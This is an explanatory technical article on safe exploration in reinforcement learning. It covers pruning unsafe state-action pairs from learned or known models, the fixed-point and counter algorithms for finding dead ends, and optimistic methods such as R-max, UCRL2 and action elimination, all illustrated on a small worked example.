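# Safe exploration in reinforcement learning by pruning unsafe actions from a learned model

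## What it means to prune an unsafe action from a learned model

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error. The agent acts in an environment, observes what happens, receives a numerical reward and gradually settles on behaviour that earns more of it. Learning this way is dangerous where errors do real damage, as with robots, vehicles or medical treatment. Researchers in safe exploration look for ways an agent can gather the experience it needs with little or no harm.

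In one family of methods, the agent records which actions led to harm in which states, removes those actions from those states in its model of the environment, and plans with what remains. Whether the result is safe depends on how "safe" is defined and on how much the agent can infer from a record with no accidents.

### Models, policies and exploration

A Markov decision process (MDP) is the usual mathematical description of an environment. It has a set of states, a set of actions available in each state, rewards, and, for every state and action, a probability for each possible next state. These probabilities depend only on the current state and action. The agent always sees which state it is in. A policy is a rule for choosing actions. The simplest kind fixes one action for each state, while others choose at random with set probabilities or take the history into account.

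Pruning deletes a single state-action pair, meaning one action in one particular state, from the choices open to the agent and its planner. Hard braking, for example, is fine on a dry road but dangerous on ice, so deleting it in every state would also remove it where it is safe.

An agent that knew every transition probability could compute a good policy without acting. In reinforcement learning, the agent has to learn by acting. A model-free method keeps a running estimate of how good each state-action pair is. A model-based method counts how often each next state followed each pair, and plans with the resulting learned model. Storing the counts takes more memory, but the agent learns more from each try. Ashok, Křetínský and Weininger (2019), in *PAC Statistical Model Checking for Markov Decision Processes and Stochastic Games*, give a toy case in which an earlier model-free algorithm needed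 over a billion steps before its first update, while their model-based one could tighten a bound after five tries of one action. The counts also help with pruning because they record where each action led, so the agent can trace harm back to earlier choices.

Exploration means trying state-action pairs the agent still knows little about. *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026), for example, combines exploration with restrictions on actions. The agent estimates transition probabilities as it explores, and the method uses these estimates to compute a shield, which limits the agent in each state to actions judged safe enough. The shield may start out conservative and adapts as the estimates improve. The method assumes the agent knows from the start which next states are possible after each pair (the transition graph), but not how likely they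 are.

### A small example

An episode starts in state s1 and ends in G (goal) or F (failure). Arriving in F is the violation.

| State | Action | Next state | Reward on reaching G |
|---|---|---|---|
| s1 | shortcut | s2 | |
| s1 | detour | s4 | |
| s2 | on | s3 | |
| s2 | back | s1 (0.9) or s3 (0.1) | |
| s3 | left | G (0.8) or F (0.2) | 10 |
| s3 | right | G (0.5) or F (0.5) | 10 |
| s4 | walk | G | 4 |
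| s4 | jump | G (0.95) or F (0.05) | 6 |

An agent that maximizes only reward takes the shortcut, goes on, and turns left, which yields an average reward of 0.8 × 10 = 8. The detour with a jump yields 5.7 on average, and the detour on foot always yields 4.

A pair is directly unsafe if it can cause a violation on the very next step, however small the chance. Three pairs in the table are directly unsafe: left in s3, right in s3, and jump in s4. An agent in s4 can still walk, so reaching s4 does not force it to take a directly unsafe action. But both actions available in s3 are directly unsafe, which makes s3 a dead-end state, where the agent can only choose between a larger and a smaller risk.

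The three pairs are therefore not the only unsafe ones. Castellano, Min and colleagues (2021), in *Learning to Act Safely with Limited Exposure and Almost Sure Certainty*, count a pair as unsafe if it can cause damage at once or if it can lead to a state in which every action is unsafe. Going on from s2 never leads directly to F, but it always leads to s3, where every action is unsafe, so it is indirectly unsafe. This makes more pairs unsafe, and an algorithm that works backwards from the violations finds them all.

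*Provably Safe PAC-MDP Exploration Using Analogies* (Roderick, Nagarajan and Kolter, 2021) illustrates the delay with a tightrope walker who has lost balance and can no longer prevent a fall, but has not fallen yet. In the paper's set-up, the agent knows beforehand which state-action pairs are directly dangerous, but still has the difficult task of learning which seemingly safe pairs lead to them.

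### Three safety requirements

So far "unsafe" has meant "able to lead to a violation that no later choice rules out". That fits one definition of safety, and the literature has several. Wachi, Shen and Sui (2024), in *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, list seven formal versions. Three types of requirement matter for pruning:

- No violation, with probability one: P(a violation ever occurs) = 0.
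- A violation probability below a threshold ν: P(a violation occurs) ≤ ν.
- An expected cost within a budget d: E(total cost) ≤ d, where each harmful step adds to the cost.

The threshold and the budget are easy to confuse because they coincide in the example. An episode ends at F, so with a cost of 1 per failure, the expected cost equals the probability of failing. They can differ when one run can contain several violations. Suppose one run in a hundred has ten violations and the others have none. The expected number per run is 0.1, but the probability of any violation is only 0.01. If ten runs in a hundred have one violation each, the expected number is still 0.1, but the probability rises to 0.1.

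Wachi and colleagues note that the probability of at least one violation never exceeds the expected number of violations, so a tight enough limit on the expected number also keeps the probability below a chosen threshold. *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses this for humanoid and aerial robots. Over T + 1 steps, it adds 1 − δ/(T + 1) for each unsafe state and subtracts δ/(T + 1) for each safe one. Keeping the expected total at or below zero keeps the expected number of unsafe states, and therefore the violation probability, at or below δ. Discounting later steps adds a small error, which goes to zero as the discount factor approaches 1. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, so it can exclude policies that would have met the threshold.

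An expected-cost budget also doesn't limit the cost of any single run. *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) guarantees with high probability that every policy the learner selects has an average cost within the budget, but notes that individual runs may exceed it.

A probability of safety must also specify the time span it covers. If an agent is safe with probability 0.99 at each step, independently of the other steps, it has less than a 1% chance of completing 500 steps without a violation. Roderick and colleagues therefore require safety over an entire run of any length. They warn against confusing this with high-probability safety at each step, under which a violation is bound to happen eventually.

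The distinctions disappear when expected damage is zero. Because damage is never negative, good runs cannot offset bad ones, so zero expected damage means that no damage occurs, with probability one.

### Which of them pruning can enforce

Pruning individual unsafe pairs, both direct and indirect, leaves exactly the policies that meet the probability-one requirement. If the agent starts in a state that is not a dead end and avoids every unsafe pair, each step takes it to another state with a safe action left. Conversely, a policy that might take an unsafe pair at some point has a positive probability of a violation. In *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs*, Heck, Macák and colleagues (2026) restate this as the known theorem that, for a threshold of zero, blocking actions state by state makes every policy safe and does not interfere with any policy that was already safe.

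The drawback is that pruning ignores the size of a risk. In the example, only the detour on foot remains, and the average reward falls from 8 to 4. Pruning would remove the jump even if its chance of failure were one in a billion.

The result for a threshold of zero does not extend to higher thresholds. Heck and colleagues prove that for any threshold strictly between 0 and 1, there is a five-state MDP in which no shield can both make every policy safe and leave every safe policy unchanged. In the MDP for a threshold of 0.5, the agent moves to one of two states with equal probability. Each state offers a harmless action and one that always leads to failure. A policy that takes the fatal action in only one of the states fails half the time, which is allowed, but a policy that takes it in both always fails. In any one run, the shield has information only about the state the agent reached, but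 whether it should allow the fatal action there depends on what the agent would have done in the other state.

The same state-action pair can be acceptable after one history and not after another. One of the paper's examples amounts to three successive risks of 0.1, and the agent can avoid only the first two. Two risks stay under a threshold of 0.2 (the total is 0.19), but three exceed it (0.271). Whether the agent may take the second risk therefore depends on whether it took the first, which a list of forbidden state-action pairs cannot record.

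Expected-cost budgets raise a related difficulty, because the best policy may have to randomise. Suppose the budget in the running example is 0.1 expected failures. The shortcut, followed by on and left, fails with probability 0.2, which exceeds the budget. The jump fails with probability 0.05, which leaves half the budget unused. The best policy takes the shortcut with probability one third and the detour with a jump otherwise. It fails exactly 10% of the time and averages about 6.5, against 5.7 for always jumping. Pruning can only keep the shortcut, which lets the agent take it every time, or remove it, which rules out the better policy.

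*Provably Efficient Sample Complexity for Robust CMDP* (2025) notes more generally that, under a constraint on an average, mixing a high-reward action that violates the constraint with a safe one can be strictly better than any single action. *Deterministic Policies for Constrained Reinforcement Learning in Polynomial Time* (2024) objects that such randomised policies can behave undesirably, and gives the example of a self-driving car that changes lanes at random. However, optimal randomised policies for expected-cost constraints can be computed efficiently, while finding optimal deterministic ones is NP-hard, which means that no known algorithm solves every case efficiently.

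Under the weaker requirements, pruning can still serve as a conservative approximation. With a threshold of 0.05, deleting the shortcut and keeping the jump is safe whatever the agent does next. Pruning is also exact for one kind of budget, a hard limit of M units of damage in any run. Castellano and colleagues add the remaining allowance to the state, so "in s4 with one failure left" and "in s4 with none left" become different states. A violation then means exceeding the allowance, and ordinary pruning applies. Applying this to the example would require episodes that continue after a failure. Adding the allowance also makes the model larger, because it needs a copy of every state for each possible allowance.

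### What a clean record proves

The probability-one requirement is convenient for a learner because it depends only on which transitions are possible, so the agent never needs to estimate how likely they are. After a single fall, the agent can permanently rule out the jump.

Showing that an action is safe is harder. If each jump has a 5% chance of ending in a fall, more than a third of agents will still make twenty jumps without falling (0.95 to the power of 20 is about 0.36), and their records will look the same as if falling were impossible. More tries make such luck rarer but never rule it out, because a transition can always be rarer still. Kueffner, Meggendorfer and colleagues (2026) explain the problem with a coin in *Confidence Sequences for Online Statistical Model Checking of Markov Decision Processes*. If heads has any chance at all, someone who tosses the coin forever will eventually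 see it with probability one. Otherwise, the probability is zero. Nobody can tell the two cases apart from a finite run of tails. For questions about an unlimited future, one overlooked transition can therefore change the answer completely, and no general guarantee is possible without prior knowledge.

A modest piece of prior knowledge repairs this: a minimum transition probability, a known number p such that every transition either has probability zero or has probability at least p. Daca, Henzinger and colleagues (2015), in *Faster Statistical Model Checking for Unbounded Temporal Properties*, showed that for systems without choices of action this one number is enough to give statistical guarantees about unlimited runs. Ashok and colleagues apply the same reasoning to MDPs. If a transition exists, a single try misses it with probability at most 1 − p, and n independent tries all miss it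 with probability at most (1 − p)ⁿ. To push that below a permitted error δ, the agent needs

n ≥ ln δ / ln(1 − p).

Going back from s2 leads to s3 with probability 0.1. The chance of not seeing this transition in 29 tries is 0.9²⁹, or about 4.7%. A fall during a jump has probability 0.05, so it takes 59 tries to bring the chance of missing it below 5%. In general, a transition with probability p takes roughly 3/p tries at this error level, so a minimum transition probability of 0.001 requires about 3,000 tries of each state-action pair.

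If an agent has only ever seen "back" return to s1, its learned model will lack the transition from s2 to s3, and it will treat "back" as a reliable way out of s2. It will then have no reason to prune the shortcut either, so this one gap makes two unsafe pairs look safe.

The 5% is the chance that the agent would have missed a transition that exists, which is different from the chance that the action is unsafe given the clean record. It also applies to only one pair at a time, and the example has eight. To keep the chance of missing a violation in any of them below 5%, the agent can allow each pair an eighth of the error. With p = 0.05, that raises the number of tries per pair from 59 to 99.

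The method depends on the designer setting p correctly. Suppose the designer sets it at 0.1, but the jump fails with probability 0.05. The agent will judge the jump safe after 29 tries without a fall, which will happen about 23% of the time even though the jump is unsafe.

Daca and colleagues point to chemical reaction systems as a source of such a number, since bounds on the reaction rates are typically known. Kueffner and colleagues also report the opposite view, that a lower bound is hard to justify for something like an error rate, while the list of possible outcomes is often plain. In that case the agent can start from the transition graph. *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) runs its experiments with either a known graph or a known minimum, and describes the latter as a common workaround.

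An agent may not need the full graph. Ashok and colleagues also tried telling their algorithm only how many next states each state-action pair has. An agent that has seen one of the two possible outcomes of "back" can then tell that another remains. They tested the algorithm on 16 benchmark problems, giving it 30 minutes on each to bound the probability of reaching a target. Given the number of next states, it narrowed the answer to within 0.1 on all 16. Given only the minimum transition probability, it did so on six and learned nothing useful on five. These tasks involved estimation rather than pruning, but the agent lacks the same knowledge in both.

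An agent that must never cause a violation needs some assumption of this kind. Roderick and colleagues assume a known minimum because their agent may not take an action until it knows every state in which it could land. The agent cannot safely learn this by trying the action, because any of the 59 jumps needed to show that the jump is safe could end in a fall, and on average the first fall comes at the twentieth.

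## Removing unsafe actions from a known model (1980s to 2000s)

Some agents start with the transition graph because an engineer has listed which next states can follow each state-action pair. Before its first step, such an agent can work out that the jump is unsafe and find every indirectly unsafe pair by reasoning backwards from the violation.

In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2017) explain why this is necessary using the example of a car heading for a cliff. The car has to slow down long before the edge, while nothing looks wrong yet. A car travelling at 20 m/s needs 100 metres to stop if it brakes at 2 m/s², the rate that Cano Córdoba, Palmisano and colleagues (2023) assume for cars in *Safety Shielding under Delayed Observation*. At that speed, every position within 100 metres of the edge is a dead-end state unless the car can steer away.

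A pair is unsafe if it can lead to a violation or a dead-end state, and a state is a dead end if it has no safe pair left. These definitions also serve as rules for finding all unsafe pairs and dead-end states. The rules usually have to be applied more than once, because a newly found dead-end state makes more pairs unsafe, which can create more dead-end states further back.

### Supervisory control

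These rules come partly from control engineering. In *Supervisory Control of a Class of Discrete Event Processes* (1987), Ramadge and Wonham studied systems that change through separate events and asked when a controller can keep such a system within a set of legal event sequences. Their 1989 survey, *The Control of Discrete Event Systems*, explains the theory with examples from factories and communication networks.

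Some events are controllable, meaning the controller can disable them. Others, such as a machine breaking down or a network losing a packet, are uncontrollable. The controller, which Ramadge and Wonham call a supervisor, observes the events so far and decides which controllable events to disable next, but it never forces an event to happen. Pruning likewise removes some actions and leaves the agent to choose among the rest. Uncontrollable events play the role of chance in an MDP.

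Let L be the set of all event sequences the system can produce, Σᵤ the set of uncontrollable events, and K the (non-empty) set of sequences the designer wants to allow, including all their beginnings. A supervisor can enforce exactly K if and only if

KΣᵤ ∩ L ⊆ K.

In words, if an uncontrollable event can follow an allowed sequence, the longer sequence must be allowed too. When K fails this test, the supervisor has to enforce a smaller set that passes. Ramadge and Wonham show that there is a single best choice. The union of any sets that pass the test also passes it, so the union of all such sets inside K is the largest. They describe the result as "minimally restrictive".

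This property does not hold when the violation threshold is above zero. In the five-state MDP of Heck and colleagues, two policies are each acceptable, but allowing every action that either one takes also allows a policy that is certain to fail.

One of the survey's examples puts a cat and a mouse in a maze of five rooms. Each door admits only one of the two animals, and the supervisor can close every door except one of the cat's, which joins rooms 1 and 3. The animals must never meet, and both must always be able to return to their starting rooms. If the cat is in room 1 and the mouse is in room 3, nothing can stop the cat from walking through the open door, so the supervisor has to prevent that combination too. In the solution, either animal may leave when both are in their starting rooms. The supervisor then locks the mouse in while the cat is out, and locks the cat in while the mouse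 is out, letting the mouse into only those rooms from which it can return.

To find the largest enforceable set, Ramadge and Wonham start with K and repeatedly remove what violates the condition. For a system with m states and a requirement described with n states, this takes at most mn rounds, and the total time is O(m²n²).

### The rules as a fixed point

The second origin is the theory of games that go on forever. Thomas's *Infinite Games and Verification* traces its algorithmic side to Church, Büchi and McNaughton. In a safety game, one player tries to keep the play out of a set of bad states, and the other tries to force it in. Pruning becomes a safety game when a hostile opponent replaces chance. The agent picks an action, and the opponent picks any next state the graph allows.

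The two traditions were in contact by the mid-1990s: Thomas (1995), in *On the synthesis of strategies in infinite games*, cites Ramadge and Wonham's survey. Maler, Pnueli and Sifakis, in *On the Synthesis of Discrete Controllers for Timed Systems*, treat program synthesis and classical control as two extremes of one problem. In the simplest version of their model, each command has a set of possible consequences, which is exactly the transition graph of an MDP. Write post(s, a) for the states that can follow action a in state s. For any set of states P, they define the controllable predecessors

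π(P) = {s : post(s, a) ⊆ P for at least one action a}.

These are the states from which the agent can make sure of being in P one step later. The safe states are then the largest set W that satisfies

W = Good ∩ π(W),

where Good contains every state except the violations. Such a set is a fixed point, because applying the right-hand side to W returns W. An episode that has reached G counts as staying there, so G is safe even though the agent has nothing left to choose.

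Maler and colleagues compute W by starting with all states and repeatedly applying the right-hand side. After i rounds, the remaining states are those from which the agent can stay safe for at least i steps. The set never grows, and there are finitely many states, so the process stops.

The word "largest" matters because of loops. If s1 offered only the shortcut and s2 offered only "back", which always returned to s1, an agent could go round this loop forever without harm. Yet the two rules would also allow both states to be called dead ends, since each state's only action would then lead to a dead end. Taking the largest safe set, or equivalently the smallest set of dead ends, rules out this circular reasoning, because a state then becomes a dead end only if a chain of reasons leads from it to a real violation.

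### One pass with a counter

The direct way to compute the fixed point is to scan the whole graph in every round. In a long chain of states, each with one action leading to the next and the last leading to F, each round may find only one new dead end. With n states and m transitions, the computation can then take time proportional to n × m.

A counter for each state avoids the repetition. *The Theory of Universal Graphs for Infinite Duration Games* (2021) gives this standard method for game graphs. For state-action pairs it works as follows:

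1. For every state t, list the pairs that can lead to t. For every state, set a counter to the number of actions available there. Put F on a worklist.
2. Take a state t off the worklist. Go through the pairs that can lead to t, delete those not yet deleted, and subtract one from the counter of the state each deleted pair belongs to.
3. If a counter reaches zero, that state is a dead end. Add it to the worklist.
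4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the worklist is empty.

On the running example, it proceeds like this:

| State taken off the worklist | Pairs deleted | Actions left |
|---|---|---|
| F | left and right in s3, jump in s4 | s3: 0, s4: 1 |
| s3 | on and back in s2 | s2: 0 |
| s2 | shortcut in s1 | s1: 1 |

Two of the eight pairs survive, the detour in s1 and walking in s4.

Each state enters the worklist at most once, since its counter reaches zero only once. The algorithm processes a transition only when it takes the transition's end state off the worklist, so it processes each transition at most once. Setting up the lists and counters takes one pass over the graph, so the total time is linear in the graph's size. The main loop often processes only some of the transitions. *Linear Time Algorithm for Weak Parity Games* (2008) notes that the work involves only transitions leading into the removed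 set, and that a state needs no counter until one of its successors is removed. In the example, the loop processes six of the twelve transitions. Scanning all twelve in every round would take four rounds, the last only to confirm that nothing changes.

The check for pairs already deleted in step 2 is easy to overlook. If "back" could lead to both s3 and F, an algorithm without the check would subtract it twice from the counter of s2, which would then reach zero even if "on" were safe.

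The counting trick is older than its use in reinforcement learning. *Algorithms and Conditional Lower Bounds for Planning Problems* (2018) credits the linear-time result for game graphs to Beeri (1980) and Immerman (1981). Immerman's paper, *Number of Quantifiers Is Better Than Number of Tape Cells*, defines reachability in graphs whose nodes are marked "and" or "or". An "and" node reaches the target only if all its successors do, while an "or" node needs just one successor that does. With F as the target, a state is an "and" node because it is a dead end only if all its actions are unsafe, and a state-action pair is an "or" node because one bad outcome makes it unsafe. Immerman also shows that this problem is complete for polynomial time, meaning that any problem solvable in polynomial time can be translated into it. Splitting the work among many processors is therefore unlikely to speed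 it up dramatically in general.

Logicians knew the same computation as a test for Horn formulas, which consist of rules such as "if left and right are both unsafe, then s3 is a dead end". Van Gelder (1995), in *Linear Time Unit Resolution for Propositional Formulas*, notes that linear-time algorithms for equivalent problems existed in the 1970s. His version counts the undecided parts of each rule without tracking which ones they are. It also stays linear when rules are added during the run, which is useful if the agent is still discovering the graph.

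Linear time helps only if the graph is of manageable size. Ramadge and Wonham warn that a system of p independent components with n states each has nᵖ states. The driving model of Cano Córdoba and colleagues allows each car 51 positions and 21 speeds, which gives 1,071 states for one car and about 1.1 million for two. A third car would bring the total to about 1.2 billion. For some coordination problems, such as limiting how many machines use a resource at once, Ramadge and Wonham can analyse each component separately and avoid building the full graph. This requires the components to be independent, and they report that even one shared event can rule out a polynomial-time algorithm.

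### Why the result is safe and removes no more than necessary

Let D be the set containing F and all the dead ends that the algorithm finds. The algorithm deletes exactly those pairs that can lead into D.

Every surviving pair leads only to states outside D. Every state outside D where the agent still has a choice has a surviving pair, because otherwise its counter would have reached zero. The surviving pairs therefore form a closed safe set, which the agent can stay inside forever regardless of the random outcomes. *Leveraging the Power of Graph Algorithms* (2022) states the corresponding property for game graphs in general.

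We must still show that no deleted pair was safe. Each state in D gets a number. F has number 0, and a dead end has the smallest number k for which every one of its actions can lead to a state numbered below k. In the example, s3 has number 1 and s2 has number 2. Let p be the smallest nonzero transition probability in the model. From a state numbered k, every policy causes a violation within k steps with probability at least pᵏ. For k = 0, the violation has already happened. For a larger k, every action has a chance of at least p of moving the agent to a state with a lower number, and from there the chance of a violation in the remaining steps is at least pᵏ⁻¹.

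This holds for policies that randomise or remember the past, since the argument covers every action they could choose. Any policy that might take a deleted pair therefore has a positive probability of a violation. In s2, the lower bound on that probability is 0.05², or 0.25%, but even the safest policy there, which goes back and then takes the detour on foot if it returns to s1, fails with probability 0.1 × 0.2 = 2%.

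This completes the proof that pruning leaves exactly the policies that meet the probability-one requirement, provided the agent starts outside D. If it starts inside D, no such policy exists. *Shielded Analysis* (Hsain and Almuhammadi, 2026) uses this second case to assess computer networks. Finding no safe defence in its model proves that none exists, whereas a failed search by trial and error would not.

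### Why only the graph matters

The proof relies only on which transitions have a probability above zero, so the algorithm deletes the same six pairs if a failure becomes rarer but remains possible. *Average Case Analysis of the Classical Algorithm for Markov Decision Processes* (2012) notes more generally that algorithms for probability-one questions about MDPs depend only on the graph.

This is also why a hostile opponent can replace chance. Any violation happens after finitely many steps, so if an opponent can force one, the same sequence of moves has a positive probability under chance. The substitution does not work for reaching a goal. Suppose an action leads to G with probability 0.1 and otherwise leaves the agent where it is. An agent that keeps trying will reach G with probability one, but an opponent who chose the outcomes could keep it away forever.

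Hsain and Almuhammadi prove that removing some of the opponent's options can enlarge the safe set but never shrink it. A graph that lacks a real transition can therefore make unsafe pairs look safe, while extra transitions that never occur in reality can only restrict the agent more than necessary. This is why Alshiekh and colleagues require a simplified model to be conservative, covering everything the real environment can do. Cano Córdoba and colleagues likewise design their driving model to overestimate how fast cars accelerate and underestimate how well they brake.

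### When no safe action is left

The main objection to the method is that it ignores probabilities. Suppose that walking from s4 also had a one-in-a-billion chance of ending in F. The algorithm would delete "walk", making s4 a dead end, and then delete the detour, making s1 a dead end too. All eight pairs would be removed, leaving the agent with no permitted action and no way to tell from the result that walking is 50 million times safer than jumping. It is hard to think of an action by a physical robot that has no conceivable chance of harm, so a graph that included every possible outcome could easily leave the robot with no permitted actions.

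A rough model can also show no safe action in a state where there is no real danger. In their driving experiments, Cano Córdoba and colleagues occasionally met such states, which they attributed to errors from dividing positions and speeds into discrete steps. The cars never violated the safety requirement in these tests. They also observe that the shield guards against worst-case behaviour by others that often does not occur.

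Designers can leave very unlikely transitions out of the graph. In the example, this restores both "walk" and the detour. The guarantee then covers only runs in which the omitted transition does not occur. If the chance of a fall is one in a billion per walk, the chance of at least one fall in a million walks is still about 0.1%. But designers have to choose which transitions to omit, and many risks that are negligible on their own can add up along a route.

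A more systematic answer is to relax the requirement and allow actions whose risk is below a threshold, as later shields do. With a threshold of 0.001, the agent could take the detour and walk, but not jump. The transition graph is then no longer enough, because the shield also needs the probability of each transition.

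## Optimistic exploration and action elimination (2002 to 2010)

Often the agent has no transition graph, let alone transition probabilities, and must learn where each state-action pair leads by trying it. Around 2000, researchers worked out how an agent can do this efficiently, mainly through optimistic planning. The agent plans as if poorly known pairs were as good as the data still allow. If such a pair turns out worse than assumed, the agent has still learned something. These methods pursue reward and treat a violation like any other bad outcome, but adding a rule that deletes a pair after its first violation also limits how many violations the learning can cause.

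### R-max: earn well or learn

The first algorithm with a proof of near-optimal reward in polynomial time was Kearns and Singh's E3 (1998), which decides explicitly whether to explore or to use what it has learned. Brafman and Tennenholtz (2002), in *R-max*, dropped that decision. Their agent always follows the best plan in its learned model, but the model starts out far too rosy. For an MDP, the algorithm works like this:

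1. Add an imaginary state to the model, where every action pays the maximum reward Rmax and leads back to the same state. Mark every real pair as unknown, and let each one pay Rmax and lead to the imaginary state.
2. Compute the best plan for the next T steps and follow it.
3. Whenever the agent takes an unknown pair, record the reward and the next state.
4. When a pair has m records, mark it as known, replace its imaginary transition with the observed frequencies, and plan again.

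Let q be the probability that the current plan tries an unknown state-action pair within T steps. The model's predictions are accurate for runs that avoid unknown pairs (ignoring small estimation errors), and on other runs they overestimate the average reward by at most Rmax. The plan therefore earns at most q × Rmax less than predicted. Because the model never underestimates a plan's value, the prediction is at least as high as the true optimum, so the agent comes within q × Rmax of the optimum. With Rmax = 10, either the agent earns within 1 of the optimum per step, or it has at least a 10% chance of trying an unknown pair in the next T steps.

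This learning is finite because each pair becomes known after m tries. Brafman and Tennenholtz conclude that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the agent's average reward gets within 2ε of the optimum in a number of steps polynomial in the number of states N, the number of actions, T, 1/ε and 1/δ.

The proof requires m to be at least (4NT × Rmax/ε)³. For the running example, counting only the four states that offer a choice and using three-step plans and ε = 1, this is 480³, or about 110 million tries of each pair. An implementer can set m far lower but loses the guarantee. Even so, Rao and Whiteson report that R-max performs poorly in practice, because it explores each state at random until it has learned that state's parameters with confidence.

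Even a small m is a safety problem. With m = 100, testing left, right and jump causes 20 + 50 + 5 = 75 falls on average. Brafman and Tennenholtz openly accept this kind of loss because, without prior knowledge, an agent cannot conclude that an action is good unless it has tried the others.

### Confidence sets instead of a threshold

R-max treats a pair with m − 1 records exactly like one the agent has never tried. Strehl and Littman (2008), in *An analysis of model-based Interval Estimation for Markov Decision Processes*, analysed a method that uses the data from the start. After n tries of a pair, the agent has observed frequencies p̂ for the next states. It considers every distribution p̃ that satisfies

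‖p̃ − p̂‖₁ ≤ √(2[ln(2ˢ − 2) − ln δ′] / n).

The left side sums the absolute differences over all S possible next states, where S is also the exponent in the formula, and δ′ is the permitted chance that the true distribution lies outside the set. The average reward has a similar interval. The agent then plans with the most favourable values in these sets. It can easily find the most favourable distribution by adding half the permitted distance to the probability of the best next state and taking the same amount from the worst ones.

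An optimistic planner shifts probability away from the worst next state, which is often the violation. Suppose an agent in s3 has gone left ten times and fallen twice. With six states and δ′ = 0.05, the permitted distance is 1.19, so the planner may shift up to 0.6 of the probability, and it plans as if going left never failed. After 100 tries and 20 falls, it puts the risk at about 1%. Even after 200 falls in 1,000 tries, it uses 14% when the true risk is 20%. An agent meant to avoid harm needs a separate rule for observed violations, because optimistic planning underestimates their risk.

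Strehl and Littman bound the number of steps at which the agent's policy is more than ε worse than the best policy from its current state. With A actions and a discount factor γ, this number is at most of order

S²A / (ε³(1 − γ)⁶),

ignoring logarithmic factors, with probability at least 1 − δ. A simpler variant, which plans with the observed frequencies and adds a bonus proportional to 1/√n to each reward, has the same bound. So does R-max, so the bound gives no reason to prefer interval estimation. Its advantage is that it can abandon a clearly inferior action early, while R-max tries every action it considers m times. Strehl and Littman point to one-state problems where this makes it provably better. Rao and Whiteson object that it needs careful tuning.

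This count of mistakes is a weak safety measure. It doesn't limit when mistakes happen, so a serious one can come very late. It also compares the agent's choices only with the best it can do from its current state. Once an agent has entered s3, going left doesn't count as a mistake, because no action there is better.

### UCRL2 and the price of a wrong turn

A stricter measure is regret, the reward the agent loses compared with a policy that was optimal from the beginning. Jaksch, Ortner and Auer (2010), in *Near-optimal Regret Bounds for Reinforcement Learning*, used it to analyse an algorithm called UCRL2. At step t, UCRL2 allows each pair's transition probabilities to differ from the observed ones by a total of

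√(14S log(2At/δ) / n).

It picks the most favourable MDP within these limits and follows a near-optimal policy for it. Once the number of tries of some pair has doubled, it computes a new one. With rewards between 0 and 1, its regret after T steps (T now being the whole learning time) is, with probability at least 1 − δ, at most

34 × D × S × √(A × T × log(T/δ)).

The loss per step therefore shrinks towards zero. Jaksch and colleagues also show that no algorithm can guarantee an expected regret below 0.015 × √(DSAT) on every MDP. They further show that the earlier bounds for R-max translate into regret bounds that grow at least as fast as T to the power 2/3.

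The diameter D is the average time the quickest policy takes to get from one state to another, for the two states where this takes longest. It appears in the bound because a wrong action can take the agent into a bad region, from which it may need D steps to return. If a violation is permanent, the agent cannot return, so the diameter is infinite and the bound gives no guarantee. If a fall instead only sends the agent back to s1, one step later, the diameter of the example is 8.6 steps (from s4 to F), but the bound still exceeds the largest possible loss for roughly the first 130 million steps.

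An agent can also have low regret and still commit many violations. The policy with the highest reward in the example goes left in s3, so an agent with zero regret falls in one run out of five. An agent that always takes the safe detour on foot loses 4 per run relative to that policy, however long it learns. For a pruned model, regret therefore only makes sense when measured against the best safe policy.

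### The bounds that replaced them

Later work has superseded all three original bounds. In the discounted setting, a modified R-max reduced the dependence on the number of states from quadratic to linear. *PAC Bounds for Discounted MDPs* (2012) gave upper and lower bounds that match up to logarithmic factors. The upper bound assumes that each action has at most two possible next states.

For average reward, the gap between UCRL2's bound and the lower bound took longer to close. Boone and Zhang (2024), in *Achieving Tractable Minimax Optimal Regret in Average Reward MDPs*, gave the first polynomial-time algorithm with the best possible rate, √(HSAT) up to logarithmic factors. Here H is the largest difference in long-run reward between two starting states. It never exceeds the diameter, and the algorithm doesn't need to know it in advance. However, Zamir, Zurek and Chen (2026), in *Optimal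 Variance-Dependent Regret Bounds for Infinite-Horizon MDPs*, point out that the algorithm's proven bound reaches this rate only when T is at least H¹⁰S⁴⁰A²⁰. With six states and two actions, S⁴⁰A²⁰ alone exceeds 10³⁷. Zamir and colleagues keep the optimal rate and reduce the remaining terms to about H²S³A when H is unknown. In deterministic MDPs, their algorithm's regret hardly grows with time.

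*Settling the Sample Complexity of Online Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) gives an algorithm for tasks that restart after a fixed number of steps L. With S states and A actions, its regret over K runs is of order √(SAL³K), or LK if that is smaller. This matches the lower bound for every K, apart from logarithmic factors. The first algorithm to reach the optimal rate, in 2017, needed about S³AL³ runs to do so.

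These results make learning cheaper in lost reward. They don't limit how often the agent causes harm along the way.

### Eliminating actions that earn too little

Permanently removing actions was already common in planning. MacQueen proposed it in 1966 for MDPs with known probabilities, where an action that cannot belong to an optimal policy need not be considered again. *Action Elimination and Stopping Conditions for the Multi-Armed Bandit and Reinforcement Learning* (Even-Dar, Mannor and Mansour, 2006) extended the idea to agents that are still learning.

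The agent keeps an upper and a lower estimate of the long-run reward of each state-action pair. It eliminates an action in a state once the action's upper estimate falls below the highest lower estimate in that state. With probability at least 1 − δ, the true long-run reward of every pair always lies between its two estimates, so the agent never eliminates an optimal action. Learning can stop when the two estimates differ by less than ε(1 − γ)/2 for every remaining pair, and the resulting policy is within ε of the optimum.

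Even-Dar and colleagues compared a model-free version of action elimination with Q-learning, a standard model-free method. On random MDPs with 20 states and 50 actions per state, elimination needed about 50% fewer samples than Q-learning for the same precision when each action could lead to only three states, and about 40% fewer when an action could lead to any state. In a simulated packet queue, it also did better than Q-learning that chose random actions 10% of the time, and its results varied less between repetitions.

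On the running example, however, this method removes the wrong actions. It eliminates right, which is worth 5 compared with 8 for left, and walking, which is worth 4 compared with 5.7 for jumping. With little discounting, the shortcut is worth more than the detour, and "on" is worth more than "back". The remaining actions are the shortcut, "on", left and jump, which are all unsafe, and the agent has eliminated the only two safe pairs.

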